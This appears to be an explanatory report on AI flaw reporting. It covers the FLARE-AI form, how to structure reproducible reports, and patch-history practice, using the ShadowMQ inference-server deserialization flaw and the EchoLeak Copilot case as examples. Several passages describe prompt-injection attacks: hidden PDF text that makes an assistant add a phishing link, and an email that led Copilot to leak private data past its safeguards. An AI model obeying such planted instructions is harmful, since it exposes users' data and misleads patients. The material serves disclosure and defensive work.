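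A high rejection rate may reflect poor reports rather than a careless vendor. The security company Sophos writes that only a fairly small share of the reports it receives have ever been valid, and that AI has made the problem dramatically worse. The maintainer of cURL, a widely used program for transferring data, stopped paying rewards in January 2026 after receiving large numbers of poor AI-generated reports. Readers need rejections broken down by reason to distinguish a vendor that receives many invalid reports from one that rejects valid ones.

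Response times can also be misleading. Suppose the clinic-letter company receives 100 reports, decides 45 of them in a median of five days, and leaves the other 55 waiting for more than 90 days. If it calculates the median only from the decided reports, it can advertise a five-day response, even though the median for all 100 is more than 90 days. Publishing the number of reports still open alongside the median would expose the difference.

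Very small numbers need more care. If the company listed its only report about the patient database as open, an attacker would know where to look. The company could combine categories until each contained at least five reports, or delay publishing the detailed figures until it had dealt with the weakness.

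## FLARE-AI: what a report of an AI flaw should contain

An intake log is only as useful as the reports in it. If a researcher writes only that "the assistant can be tricked," the clinic-letter company has nothing to test, and neither does an auditor who reviews the rejected report a year later.

FLARE-AI (Flaw Reporting for AI) is a free, open-source web form that helps people write fuller reports and send them to everyone who needs them. Longpre, Zhu and colleagues (2026) describe its design and the survey behind it in *FLARE-AI*, which they presented at the machine-learning conference ICML. They released a demonstration version of the form on 1 July 2026.

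### Vulnerabilities and flaws

The form accepts reports of flaws other than vulnerabilities, an idea that goes back to February 2024. That month, *Coordinated Disclosure for AI* (Cattell and Ghosh, 2024) proposed coordinated flaw disclosure, a version of coordinated vulnerability disclosure for AI. *Coordinated Flaw Disclosure for AI* (Cattell, Ghosh and Kaffee, 2024) developed the proposal later that year.

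They had two main reasons. First, the CVE Program at the time defined a vulnerability as a weakness that harms confidentiality, integrity or availability when someone exploits it. A hiring model that ranks women lower harms none of these, so a researcher who discovered the bias had no established way to report it. Second, everyone expects a model to make some mistakes. A single spam message that gets past a filter is hardly worth reporting, but a simple method for getting any message past it is. A reporter therefore usually has to show a pattern, although some behaviour is serious enough to report after one instance.

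Cattell and colleagues defined a flaw as any unexpected behaviour outside the model's stated intent and scope. Under their proposal, the vendor would state both in an extended model card, which describes what a model is for and where it fails. A vendor could try to escape criticism by stating a very narrow scope, so the proposal also covered common uses that the vendor had not foreseen. An independent panel would settle disputes. Organisers tried much of this at the DEF CON hacker conference in 2024, where participants received model cards and submitted reports with statistical evidence.

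Longpre and colleagues measure flaws against policies instead of model cards. The policy can be implicit and can concern undesirable effects outside safety and security. They define an incident as an event that has already caused harm, loss or a policy violation. They define hazards and vulnerabilities almost identically, as conditions that may lead to an incident. The main difference is that safety engineers say "hazard" and security specialists say "vulnerability".

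The terms "flaw" and "vulnerability" have moved closer in meaning since 2024, because the CVE Program's current rules also cover behaviours that breach an implicit security policy. "Flaw" is now broader mainly because it includes problems outside security, such as bias or a chatbot that encourages delusions.

### The risk of too many reports

Security teams already struggle with poor reports, and a wider category of reportable flaws will bring them more. Rumman Chowdhury, who runs the AI evaluation company Humane Intelligence, told the journalist Will Knight that FLARE-AI could be useful, but that such schemes have to manage a flood of reports, many of which may not be serious (Knight (2026), in *You Can Now Sound the Alarm on AI Behaving Badly*). Security researchers whom Longpre and colleagues consulted also worried about near-identical reports with slightly different prompts.

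FLARE-AI is designed to accept every report and sort it immediately, so that a complaint about bias goes to a different team from a report of stolen data. This handles misdirected reports well but does little to reduce the number of reports. If someone sends a bad report to ten organisations, a team at each one still has to read it. The sorting also relies on what reporters say about their own findings.

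The security researchers suggested software that recognises reports with the same meaning. FLARE-AI keeps no central store of reports, so each recipient would have to run that comparison itself. FLARE-AI also makes statistical evidence optional, but requiring evidence of a pattern, as the 2024 proposal did, would probably screen out more weak reports than sorting does.

### Twelve reporting systems compared

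Longpre and colleagues compared 12 reporting systems run or proposed by AI developers, security organisations and incident databases. They also consulted 49 experts from 32 organisations between June and August 2025. The largest group was academics (14), followed by staff of AI developers (9). The researchers identified five problems:

| Problem | What they found | What FLARE-AI does |
|---|---|---|
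| Reporting channels are hard to find | Many AI researchers did not know about OpenAI's or Anthropic's | Lists 15 reporting systems and when to use each |
| Scopes and categories differ | Some forms take only vulnerabilities, others only incidents | Accepts all flaws |
| Forms collect different details | Forms had from 7 fields (OpenAI's security bounty) to 53 (MITRE ATLAS, a database of attacks on AI) | Requires 6 fields and offers up to 30 |
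| Recipients often keep reports to themselves | 8 of the 12 coordinate with other organisations, but there is little sign that developers tell competitors | Prepares one report for several recipients |
| Few forms give guidance on illegal material | Only the AI Incident Database's form had guidance on child sexual abuse material, which can be illegal even to possess | Stops the report and directs the person to the authorities |

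Only three of the 12 systems let people report a flaw anonymously, while nine offer a way to make the flaw public. A researcher who fears legal trouble may therefore find it easier to make a flaw public than to report it anonymously.

A form's quality depends more on whether it collects details that help someone reproduce the flaw than on how many fields it has. OpenAI's security form has 7 fields and covers 11 of the kinds of information that the researchers looked for. The company's form for reporting harmful content has at least 12 fields but covers only 8.

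The comparison is also slightly dated because the researchers examined the forms between July 2025 and January 2026, before OpenAI opened its safety bounty in March. Some of the researchers work for Google or CERT/CC, whose forms are in the survey, so they had inside knowledge but were also judging their own employers' forms.

The experts disagreed most about how long the form should be. People who report flaws wanted a short form, and people who receive reports wanted more detail. Much of FLARE-AI's design is an attempt to satisfy both groups.

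### How the form works

The form has eight steps, but most reporters will see only some of its questions. It works roughly like this:

1. The reporter answers three yes-or-no questions: whether the flaw has already caused harm, whether someone with bad intent could use it, and whether it involves child sexual abuse material. A yes to the last one ends the report. The other two answers sort it into one of four types: real-world incident, security incident, vulnerability or hazard.
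2. The reporter identifies the AI system, or selects "unknown", and can add contact details.
3. The form shows further questions that fit the earlier answers. For example, it asks about an attacker's resources only if malicious use is plausible. It also links to the policies of the chosen product, so the reporter can check which rule the behaviour might break.
4. The reporter downloads the finished report as a file that other software can read.
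5. The form suggests recipients based on the report, and the reporter decides which of them should get it.

The file is in JSON, a format that labels each piece of information, so a vendor's software can find the affected model or the severity without anyone retyping it. A second version, JSON-LD, links the labels to shared definitions so that two organisations' programs can match labels that mean the same thing. FLARE-AI can also convert reports into the formats that CERT/CC and other recipients use.

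The reporter can stop after downloading the file and send it by ordinary email, in which case FLARE-AI's server keeps no copy. FLARE-AI also has no public register of its own, so outsiders can inspect the form's code but can't check what people have reported or how vendors responded.

### Why a model's name is not enough

Developers told Longpre and colleagues that they need a report to state the model, its version, how the person reporting the flaw accessed it and where that person was. Most existing forms ask only for the model's name or leave the other details to a free-text box.

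Anthropic's Claude shows why this is too little. It comes in several families and versions, some with an extended thinking mode in which it reasons at length before answering. People use it on Anthropic's website, through an API (an interface for other programs), or inside other companies' products, such as Cursor. The website may add a system prompt and filters that a request through the API lacks. An attack that works on the website can therefore fail when an engineer tries it through the API, and the engineer may wrongly conclude that the report is false.

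Settings also matter. Temperature controls how randomly a model chooses its words, so a higher temperature makes its answers vary more. The tools a model can use determine how much damage an attack can do, since an assistant that can send email is more dangerous than one that can only draft it. The person's location matters partly because vendors have different legal duties in different countries.

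Someone using a hosted service often can't see all of these details, and even a dated model name may cover many configurations. The reporter should write "unknown" instead of guessing, and give the exact time and the session identifier, which lets the vendor find the conversation in its logs. The logs may show which model, prompt and filters were running. They also let the vendor confirm that the conversation took place, which helps it reject reports that someone invented or an AI hallucinated.

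The reporter should save the complete outputs before contacting the vendor. Cattell and colleagues point out that once a vendor changes a hosted model, people outside the company can no longer reproduce the problem. The saved outputs may then be the reporter's only evidence.

Even the sample report in the FLARE-AI paper is imprecise about which system is affected. It covers an attack that extracts part of a model's weights and, according to its instructions, needs the API. But the field for the affected system groups ChatGPT, the API and OpenAI's testing page under one label. The version is listed as GPT-3.5-Turbo, with no date, while the description mentions stealing weights from two other models. An engineer would have to ask which model to test. A better form might require a separate entry for each model and access route.

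### The same flaw in an email and in a full report

Suppose a researcher finds a prompt injection that works on the clinic-letter assistant and on another vendor's assistant for pharmacies. The researcher could send the clinic-letter company this email:

> Your assistant has a serious prompt injection problem. I hid some text in a PDF and it put a phishing link in a patient's letter. It works on another company's product too. Please fix this urgently.

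All of this may be true, but the company doesn't know what the hidden text was, which version the researcher used or how often the attack worked. An engineer might hide different text in a PDF, get a normal letter and close the ticket, and the other vendor would not hear about the problem.

A complete report would start with a description that applies to both products:

> The attached referral letter contains an instruction, in white text on page 2, for the assistant to add a link to a false appointment page. The assistant should ignore it, but sometimes includes the link in its draft. Patients who trust the letter could enter personal details on the false page. I used invented patients and a harmless test page. I have told only the two vendors and CERT/CC. I would like to agree a publication date once fixes are available.

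It would then give the details of each test separately:

| Detail | Clinic-letter assistant | Pharmacy assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Access route | Website, using a test account | API |
| Version | "4.2" on the settings page, underlying model unknown | Model name dated 14 August 2026 |
| Mode and settings | "Detailed letter" mode, temperature unknown | Standard mode, temperature 1, system prompt attached |
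| Tools | Reads attachments, cannot send letters | Reads attachments, web search switched off |
| Time and place | 2 September 2026, 09:10 to 10:25 UTC, Britain | 3 September 2026, 13:00 to 13:20 UTC, Britain |
| Result | Link appeared in 7 of 20 attempts | Link appeared in 3 of 20 attempts |
| Evidence | All 20 drafts, with session identifiers | All 20 drafts, with request identifiers |

The description includes what the assistant should have done, because otherwise a vendor may reply that the product is working as designed. It also covers publication plans. Recipients told Longpre and colleagues that they need to know whether a flaw is already public, or soon will be, to decide how urgently to act. Of the forms in the survey, only CERT/CC's and Google's include a question about this.

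The report still doesn't establish the cause. The two assistants might share a base model, or both vendors might have made the same mistake in how they handle attachments. The form has a place for likely causes, but several academics questioned whether outsiders could know them, especially for closed systems. Researchers can include a guess if they label it as one.

### Recording a behaviour that appears in 7 of 20 attempts

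"The link appeared in 7 of 20 attempts" is much more useful than "the attack sometimes works". The observed success rate is 35%. If that is the true rate, an engineer who tries the attack once has a 65% chance of seeing nothing wrong, and one who tries three times still has a 27% chance. The engineer would need seven attempts to have about a 95% chance of seeing it at least once:

1 − 0.65⁷ ≈ 0.95

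Twenty attempts give only a rough estimate of how often an attack works. If seven succeed, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 18% to 57% (the Wilson 95% interval). That result would miss the 50% that OpenAI requires for its safety bounty, but an attack that really works half the time produces seven or fewer successes in about 13% of such tests. A researcher close to a vendor's threshold should run more attempts before giving up on the report.

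The researcher should decide on the number of attempts in advance and include the failures in the count. Each attempt should start in a new conversation, because earlier answers can influence later ones. Someone who tries ten wordings and reports only the best result will probably overstate the success rate, so it is better to pick the best wording and then test it again in new attempts.

For some flaws, the researcher also needs to run the test without the attack. If the assistant leaves out an allergy, the hidden text may not be the cause, because the assistant might occasionally leave one out anyway. The report should therefore include, for example, 20 attempts with the hidden text and 20 using the same letter with that text removed. The false link doesn't need this comparison, because its address appears only in the hidden text, so even one success shows that the assistant used that text.

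Once the vendor has a fix, it should repeat the test under the same conditions with many more attempts. To be 95% confident that the attack now works less than 1% of the time, it would need about 300 attempts with no successes. Without the success rate from the original report, nobody could tell how much the fix helped.

### Flaws that several products share

Cattell and Ghosh (2024) observed that all models of a similar type can share some design failures, which better training data doesn't remove. A report to one vendor may therefore leave many other products exposed. The reporter could contact every vendor, but Zhu, Ghosh and Longpre (2026), in *AI Needs a Better Way to Report Flaws, So We Built One*, estimate that filling in forms for a dozen organisations could take a day or more.

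The reporter may also not know whom to contact. Lauren McIlvenny, who leads threat analysis at the institute that runs CERT/CC and advised the FLARE-AI team, says that someone who spots a problem in one system isn't checking every other vendor for the same weakness. A coordinator can check other vendors. In the example, CERT/CC could ask both vendors which base model they use and, if they share one, contact its supplier.

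Sending the whole table to every recipient would show the clinic-letter company how to attack a pharmacy product that may still have no fix. It would be safer to send each vendor the shared description and its own results, and to give only the coordinator the whole table.

FLARE-AI's designers recognise part of this danger and describe access controls that would give developers the full technical details and incident databases only public information. But the form preselects databases as well as vendors if they seem relevant, so a reporter should check the list of recipients before submitting an unfixed flaw.

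### Tests of the form and its adoption

Longpre and colleagues asked security researchers to use early versions of the form to report flaws they had already found. The participants ran into unclear terms, missing "unknown" options and file uploads with no space for an explanation, and the designers corrected these problems. The sessions are good evidence that the form became easier for experts to use, but they provide little evidence about how easy it is for members of the public, whom the designers also want to reach.

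The researchers did not measure whether FLARE-AI increases the number of reports, speeds up triage or improves coordination, and they leave those questions to future work. They also have no data on repair times. A vendor could run a fairly simple test by giving some engineers ordinary emails and others structured reports about the same known flaws, and timing how long each group takes to reproduce the flaws. Faster reproduction might not lead to faster repairs if retraining or approval caused most of the delay.

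The paper describes sending reports to dozens of developers, agencies and databases, but Zhu and colleagues wrote on 1 July that the demonstration version available at launch delivered them to only a few organisations that had agreed to take part. Carnegie Mellon University's *CMU Researchers Help Close a Critical Security Gap Across AI Platforms* names one working connection, to VINCE, the platform on which CERT/CC handles vulnerability reports. CERT/CC's staff review the reports and, if warranted, arrange disclosure with the affected vendors. The designers do not seem to have published any usage figures since July, so it is unclear whether FLARE-AI has led to any repairs.

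A bill in the US Congress could give this kind of reporting more official support. The House Science Committee's *H.R. 9333, AI Flaw Reporting and Security Enhancement Act* describes a voluntary programme, run by NIST in consultation with CISA, with common definitions and a national database of AI flaws. According to Knight, members of the FLARE-AI group advised on the bill. The database could show outsiders whether the same flaw keeps appearing in different products, but it would depend on vendors' willingness to contribute.

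## One copied flaw in several AI inference servers

A shared database of AI flaws would be most useful for a weakness that appears in several products. In November 2025, Oligo Security, a company that sells tools for detecting attacks on running software, described such a weakness in programs from Meta, NVIDIA, Microsoft and Modular, and in the open-source projects vLLM and SGLang. Oligo named the pattern ShadowMQ. In some cases, developers had copied the vulnerable code from one project into another.

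These programs are inference servers, which load a model's weights and answer requests. The clinic-letter company would need one to run its fine-tuned model on its own machines. Much of the servers' code is public, along with its change history, so outsiders can compare what each project changed, when, and what it told its users.

### The weakness

A large model often runs on several processors or machines, so the parts of an inference server have to send each other data. The sender turns an object in memory into bytes, and the receiver turns the bytes back into an object, a step called deserialization. The affected projects used ZeroMQ, a messaging library, with pickle, a format built into Python.

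A pickle message contains both data and instructions for rebuilding an object, and the receiver carries out those instructions. This lets developers send almost any object, but it also means that anyone who can send a message may be able to run their own code on the receiving machine. Python's documentation warns against using pickle on untrusted data. Formats such as JSON avoid the problem because they hold only data.

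The danger depends on who can reach the connection. Pickle may be acceptable between trusted machines on a closed network, but the vulnerable servers accepted messages without checking who sent them. Oligo found thousands of ZeroMQ connections open to the internet, some clearly on working inference servers. That count includes connections from any program that uses ZeroMQ, so it doesn't show how many machines were vulnerable.

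This weakness is not specific to AI, and neither are most reported vulnerabilities in AI software. Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Demystifying LLM Supply Chain Vulnerabilities in the Wild*, classed 81.5% of 529 vulnerabilities in 77 projects as traditional. *Towards Demystifying and Repairing LLM-in-the-Loop Vulnerabilities* (2026) reviewed 2,888 vulnerabilities in 230 open-source components and found only 116 specifically connected to language models. The two papers used different criteria for what counts as AI-specific, but both results suggest that ordinary patch records can cover most of the problem.

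### What the projects published

The table combines Oligo's account with vulnerability records from the projects and CERT/CC. SGLang has two rows because researchers found the same weakness in other parts of its code after Oligo's report.

| Project | Reported | Fixed | CVE identifier | Completeness of the fix | Public explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meta Llama Stack | 29 September 2024 | 10 October 2024, version 0.0.41 | CVE-2024-50050 | Replaced pickle with JSON | Two sentences on the cause and the change |
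| vLLM | Not stated | New default engine in version 0.8.0, before the advisory of 6 May 2025 | CVE-2025-30165 | Maintainers chose not to repair the old engine | Affected setups, reason for the decision and a workaround |
| NVIDIA TensorRT-LLM | Not stated | By 29 April 2025, version 0.18.2 | CVE-2025-23254 | Added a check on messages; similar flaws emerged in 2026 | One sentence on the cause, one on the consequences |
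| Modular Max Serve | Not stated | June 2025, according to Oligo | CVE-2025-60455 | Replaced pickle with msgpack, another data format | One sentence, with links to a public issue and the code changes |
| SGLang, code adapted from vLLM | Not stated | Only partly, as of November 2025 | None, according to Oligo | Incomplete | Oligo's report |
| SGLang, three later flaws | Two on 4 February 2026; CERT/CC identified the third on 11 March | By 7 April 2026, version 0.5.10 | CVE-2026-3059, CVE-2026-3060, CVE-2026-3989 | Fixed these three; others remained | CERT/CC's notice |
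| Microsoft Sarathi-Serve | Not stated | Unfixed as of November 2025 | None, according to Oligo | No fix | Oligo's report |

Meta's case has the fullest timeline, though it comes from the finder, Oligo Security. According to Oligo's *CVE-2024-50050*, Meta assessed the report within a day and released a fix 11 days after receiving it. Meta's own record, reproduced in the public vulnerability database GCVE (2024), identifies the code revision that made the change. Anyone who reads Python can confirm there that the pickle call was removed.

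vLLM's advisory contains the best explanation. The maintainers wrote that the flaw affected only an older engine spread across several machines, that this engine had been off by default since version 0.8.0, and that a fix would be "fairly invasive". They had therefore decided not to fix it, and advised anyone still using that setup to keep it on a secure network. A user can act on that.

The advisory's data fields are much less clear. GCVE's copy, *GHSA-9PCC-GVX5-R5WM* (2025), lists version 0.10.0 as fixed, though its text still includes the decision not to fix anything. Fluid Attacks' *CVE-2025-30165 vllm* lists affected versions only up to 0.8.5.post1, so a scanner using it would pass version 0.9, while one using the GCVE copy would flag it. Oligo counts the flaw as fixed because the default engine is safe. The Hacker News (2025) listed it as not fixed but addressed by the new default,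 which seems the fairest description.

NVIDIA gave users the least information about the flaw. Its record, as GCVE (2025) reproduces it, describes a "data validation issue" that someone with local access to the server could exploit. But Oligo reported that the server accepted messages over a network connection without authentication. A customer who read only NVIDIA's description might reasonably have delayed the update.

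The severity scores conflict for similar reasons. Meta rated its flaw 6.3 out of 10, while the security company Snyk rated it 9.3. NVIDIA disclosed more deserialization flaws in May 2026. It scored two of them 7.5 and 6.3, while the US National Vulnerability Database gave both 9.8, according to Corgea, another security company. NVIDIA's scores were based on an attacker who already had some access to the machine, and the database's scores on an attacker on the network. Both can be right for different customers, so a score is of little use without the assumptions behind it.

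### Why Meta's fix did not reach the others

Meta handled its own flaw well, with a prompt reply, a fix in under two weeks and a safer format, but its fix did little for other projects. vLLM's advisory came almost seven months later, and SGLang's fixes were still incomplete after 13 months. A researcher at Orca Security found two of the three later SGLang flaws. Orca traced one of those two to code that developers added on 5 November 2025, more than a year after Meta had removed the same pattern.

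Copying explains part of this. SGLang's vulnerable file begins with "Adapted from vLLM", and Modular borrowed from both vLLM and SGLang. Because SGLang copied the code instead of using vLLM as a library, a vLLM update couldn't fix SGLang's copy, and an SBOM that lists only whole packages wouldn't list it. SGLang's developers also had no small patch to copy, because vLLM had moved to a new engine instead of repairing the old one.

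The evidence of copying is weaker for Meta and NVIDIA. The Hacker News traces the root cause to Meta's framework, but the copying that Oligo documents starts with vLLM. Meta's and NVIDIA's developers may have made the same mistake independently, since ZeroMQ's Python library offers a function that receives a message and unpickles it. The library's maintainer agreed with Oligo that this was unsafe for untrusted data and added a clear warning to the documentation, but someone who copies a working file from another project has little reason to read it.

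When Oligo published the Meta case, it wrote that several AI frameworks misused the library and promised further reports, but it did not name the other frameworks. Naming them would have told attackers where to look. As a result, the public had an advisory about only one product for months, while Oligo held the information that connected the cases.

### Searching for the same flaw elsewhere

Under NIST's root-cause practices, developers look for similar weaknesses once they understand the cause of one. SGLang is an example of an incomplete search. Orca counted more than 20 unsafe pickle calls across SGLang's code, some in parts that different teams maintain. CERT/CC published the first three flaws in March 2026. Two months later, CERT/CC's *SGLang contains two remote code execution and one path traversal vulnerability* (2026) reported more, and both code-execution flaws again came from unsafe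 deserialization.

In July, CERT/CC's *SGLang contains a vulnerable pickle deserialization vulnerability through the expert-parallel subsystem* (2026) reported another flaw. There was no patch at the time, and the maintainers had not replied. They had started moving the code to a safer format, but pickle was still enabled by default.

Security researchers at Antiproof were also searching. On 10 March 2026 they reported several SGLang flaws, including one that they had found independently of Orca, which published it the next day. Once a pattern is public, a project that doesn't search its own code can expect outsiders to search it, and not all of them will report what they find.

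Searching other projects is harder because the same mistake can look quite different in another program. Dong, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Hunting Vulnerability Variants in AI Infra*, studied 688 repositories of AI software and 251 public vulnerabilities, which came from 18 projects. They found recurring patterns, such as nine deserialization flaws in the model-loading code of five projects. Two programs, for example, let a user choose a file and then loaded it unsafely. The first passed the file's location directly between functions, but the second put it into a command that it then ran. A search for code like the first program's would probably have missed the second.

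The team built InfraScope, a tool in which AI agents take a known vulnerability, work out the conditions that trigger it and look for the same conditions in another project. They gave it eight known vulnerabilities and 20 projects to search. It reported 31 candidates, of which 24 were real. Across this test and a separate case study, it found more than 20 previously unknown vulnerabilities. Developers had acknowledged 11 of them when the paper came out, and four had CVE identifiers.

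About a quarter of the candidates were false alarms, so somebody still has to check the results. That is a small burden for a project that has just fixed a serious flaw, but unchecked candidates from strangers would add to the many poor reports that projects already receive.

A project could also make the search easier by recording what it copies. Oligo learned where SGLang's code came from through its "Adapted from vLLM" line. If such lines also included the exact version, vLLM's maintainers could search public code for their project's name, find the copies and warn the owners before publishing an advisory.

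### Fixes without an advisory

The changed lines in a silent fix to open-source software are still public, and attackers may work backwards from them. *From LLMs to Agents* (2025), which compares AI tools for recognising security fixes, describes how such fixes get lost among new features and routine changes, so users update late.

Nobody seems to have measured what share of vulnerability fixes in AI frameworks come without an advisory. Most studies start from published advisories, so they leave out fixes that never received one. *LLM-Enabled Open-Source Systems in the Wild* (2026), for example, examines 295 GitHub advisories from January 2025 to January 2026. To estimate the share, a researcher would have to read a random sample of code changes, decide which ones fixed vulnerabilities, and check whether each fix had a matching advisory.

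*TitanCA* (2026), a report on AI agents that search open-source software for vulnerabilities, offers a rough substitute. Developers had confirmed and fixed 203 of the agents' findings by March 2026, of which 118 had published CVE identifiers and 85 (42%) did not. That 42% is not the share of silent fixes, because some identifiers may have been pending and a project can publish an advisory without one. The sample also covers software in general. Still, the figure suggests that anyone who counts only CVE entries will miss many fixes.

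Oligo dates Modular's fix to June 2025, but the official record, MITRE's *CVE-2025-60455* (2025), did not appear until 18 November. Its description correctly lists versions before 25.6 as affected. But the separate fields for vendor, product and version all contain "n/a", so a program that compares those fields with a hospital's inventory would find no match. The Python community's advisory database added Modular's flaw only in June 2026, as OSV's *PYSEC-2026-427* (2026) shows. It added the vLLM flaw a week later, 14 months after vLLM's own advisory.

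Sometimes it is hard to confirm even that a fix exists. GCVE's *GHSA-9w53-xr52-mwgj* (2025) lists SGLang version 0.5.4 as fixed for an earlier flaw of the same general class, although the finder had received no response from the vendor. The entry may be right, but a user would have to read the code to be sure.

### Measuring how long repairs take

Leaving out open reports distorts repair times as well as response times. Suppose the maker of an inference server receives ten vulnerability reports. It fixes six of them, after 10, 15, 20, 30, 40 and 60 days. The other four are still open after 90 days. If the company counts only the fixed cases, the median is halfway between 20 and 30:

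(20 + 30) / 2 = 25 days

With all ten reports in order, the middle two are the fifth and sixth, at 40 and 60 days:

(40 + 60) / 2 = 50 days

The second figure is twice the first. The company can calculate the second figure without knowing when it will fix the open cases, because they have already taken longer than 60 days. It can't calculate an average yet, because the four open cases don't have fix times.

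A recent report complicates the sum. Imagine an eleventh one that has been open for 25 days. Counting it as a slow repair would be unfair, and dropping it would throw away the fact that it has already lasted 25 days. Medical researchers have the same problem with patients who are still alive when a study ends, and their usual solution, the Kaplan–Meier method, works here too. At each repair, it multiplies the share of reports still open by

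1 − (reports fixed that day / reports still open and under observation)

The eleventh report counts in the denominator until day 25 and then drops out. The estimated share still open is 52% after day 40 and 42% after day 60, so the median is now 60 days. Anyone can do this calculation if the vendor publishes the dates of all its reports.

Published studies often count only fixed cases. *SoK* (2026), a review of AI's effect on vulnerability research, uses 1,417 advisories from the Zero Day Initiative, a programme that buys vulnerability reports and passes them to vendors. The median time from report to release was between 96 and 119 days in every year from 2016 to 2026. This suggests that AI has not yet slowed repairs, despite the extra reports, but the evidence is limited. The programme gives vendors 120 days, so the median may mostly reflect that deadline, and a growing backlog of unfixed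 reports would not affect it.

*An Empirical Study of Vulnerable Package Dependencies in LLM Repositories* (2025) comes closer to AI software, covering 52 open language models and the outside packages they use. Only 17.3% of the models had proposed code changes related to vulnerabilities, although developers could make 79% of the fixes by updating a package. A median repair time would leave out the models whose developers never proposed a fix.

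ShadowMQ gives very few usable repair times. Meta took 11 days, and SGLang took at most 62 days for the two flaws that Orca reported. Averaging those two numbers could make AI projects look reasonably quick, but the average would leave out Sarathi-Serve because it had no fix.

### Why a high CVE count can be a good sign

Sarathi-Serve's flaw was unfixed and also had no CVE identifier, while Llama Stack had a CVE identifier for a flaw that Meta fixed. A simple count of CVEs would therefore make Sarathi-Serve look safer than Llama Stack.

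A CVE entry exists only if someone looked for a vulnerability, found it, reported it and obtained a number. More people look for vulnerabilities in popular projects, and projects with good disclosure policies lose fewer reports before a number is assigned. Payment also affects the number of entries. Of the 529 vulnerabilities that Wang and colleagues studied, 348 came from huntr, a platform that pays people to find flaws in AI software. A project outside such a programme could have just as many flaws but far fewer entries.

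A low vulnerability count can be misleading. In their February 2025 paper, programs for serving models averaged 2.3 vulnerabilities each, compared with 10 for applications and user interfaces. The ShadowMQ advisories for vLLM, TensorRT-LLM and Modular all came later. The average was probably low partly because few people had yet examined how these servers passed messages.

Sometimes a high CVE count does mean poor code. SGLang received at least seven CVE identifiers for unsafe deserialization between September 2025 and July 2026, and outsiders did most of the work of finding and publishing the flaws. The repetition is more concerning than the total. A buyer comparing two projects should look at how often the same cause recurs, how many reports remain open and whether the developers find any of the flaws themselves.

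### What a patch history should contain

A useful patch history would have an entry for every confirmed vulnerability, including those the project decides not to fix. Each entry needs:

- The dates of the report, the code change, the release and the advisory, with a note of any later edit. vLLM's record has a revision date of 5 December 2025 but no account of what changed.
- The first affected version and the first fixed one, in data fields that agree with the text.
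- The cause, the change that introduced it and, for copied code, the original project and version.
- The severity score and the assumptions behind it, such as whether an attacker needs access to the local network.
- What the fix changes and what it leaves in place. CERT/CC's proposed patch for SGLang moved to a safer format but kept pickle as a fallback for older parts, so "now uses msgpack" would have been only half true.
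- Where the developers searched for the same mistake, what they found and which other projects they told.
- For an unfixed flaw, the reason and a workaround.

Anyone can compare such an entry with open-source code, and a closed-source vendor could show the code changes to an auditor. Most of the entry can be public as soon as users have a fix. The list of similar weaknesses should stay private until the other projects have fixed theirs, and working attack code should stay private while many users are running old versions.

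Many AI servers in use probably still have known flaws. Wang and colleagues examined 63,243 AI services that anyone could reach over the internet and found that 45.6% had at least one known vulnerability that an attacker could exploit remotely. A patch history doesn't show which version anyone has installed, so the hospital should ask the clinic-letter company which inference server it uses, which version it is running and when it last updated the server.

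## EchoLeak: a fix inside a hosted AI assistant

The clinic-letter company can tell the hospital which version of an inference server it runs. The hospital could not get a comparable answer about Microsoft 365 Copilot, an AI assistant in Word, Outlook, Teams and other office programs, because Microsoft runs and updates Copilot on its own servers. In 2025, Microsoft fixed a serious prompt injection vulnerability in Copilot on those servers. The security startup Aim Security had discovered the vulnerability and named it EchoLeak (CVE-2025-32711).

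### The weakness and the repair

To answer a question, Copilot searches the user's emails, files and chats and passes relevant material to a language model. An outsider could send an employee an email containing instructions for the model. If Copilot later retrieved that email, the model might follow the instructions and put private information into a web address in its answer. The employee's software would then contact that address, sending the information to the attacker without the employee clicking on anything.

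*Breaking down 'EchoLeak', the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability* (Ravia, 2025) is the finders' own account. An attacker could have obtained anything in the model's context, including earlier chats, documents and Teams messages. The attack got past four safeguards: a filter for injected instructions, a tool that removes outside links, a browser rule limiting which sites images can load from, and Copilot's naming of its sources. Ravia knew of no administrator setting that could have prevented it.

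Most of the known dates come from Aim's co-founder, Adir Gruss, who spoke to Fortune for *New Microsoft Copilot flaw signals broader risk of AI agents being hacked* (Goldman, 2025). Aim found the weakness in January 2025 and reported it to Microsoft. Microsoft tried a fix in April, then discovered related problems in May. *EchoLeak* (Reddy and Gujral, 2025), an academic case study, dates the full fix to the same month. Microsoft and Aim both went public on 11 June.

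Gruss counted five months in all, which he called very slow for such a flaw. He attributed the delay partly to the weakness being new, because it took time to find the right teams at Microsoft and teach them about it. Aim held back its research until the fix was complete and hoped that other vendors would then check their own products.

Microsoft told Fortune that the flaw had not affected any customers. Its statement didn't explain how it knew.

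### What an outsider could learn

According to heise online's *Critical vulnerability in Microsoft 365 Copilot shows risk of AI agents*, Microsoft rated the flaw critical and told customers that nobody had exploited it, that it was fixed, and that they did not need to do anything. Microsoft published the notice only for transparency. GCVE's *CVE-2025-32711* (2025) reproduces Microsoft's CVE record, which describes the flaw in one sentence.

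| Question | Microsoft's CVE record | Other public sources |
|---|---|---|
| What was affected? | Microsoft 365 Copilot, with a dash in place of a version | Ravia lists the data at risk |
| How serious was it? | 9.3 out of 10 | The US National Vulnerability Database scored it 7.5 |
| When did Microsoft learn of it? | Left out, though Microsoft reserved the CVE number on 9 April 2025 | January 2025, according to Aim |
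| When did the repair take effect? | Left out | May 2025, after an incomplete attempt in April |
| What did Microsoft change? | Left out | Reddy and Gujral mention stricter filtering and new options to restrict outside messages |
| How did Microsoft test the repair? | Left out | Apparently nothing |

The two scores differ because Microsoft assumed the attack could reach beyond the vulnerable component and slightly alter data, while the database assumed neither. Microsoft gave the higher score, unlike NVIDIA with its inference server. Microsoft also marked the exploit as unproven, although Aim had built a working demonstration.

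EchoLeak was one of several similar flaws in Copilot. *Trust No AI* (2024) describes one that a researcher found in February 2024 and Microsoft fixed that July. Like EchoLeak, it used an email to extract private data, but the user had to click a link. STAR Labs' *CVE-2025-53787* (2025) and *CVE-2025-53774* (2025) each list another information leak from August 2025, with a severity score but no summary. In May 2026 Microsoft published another notice, *M365 Copilot Information Disclosure Vulnerability* (2026), under the same title as EchoLeak's. A buyer can't tell from these entries whether Microsoft keeps repairing the same weakness or has fixed several unrelated ones.

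### A patch history without patches

One large advantage of hosting is that Microsoft fixes a cloud service for every user at once, as the company points out in *Anatomy of a Cloud Service Security Update* (2022). After the EchoLeak fix, no hospital was still running the old version of Copilot because someone had forgotten to update it.

Copilot's customers have no code, hash or earlier version to compare, so they can do almost none of the checks that worked for the inference servers.

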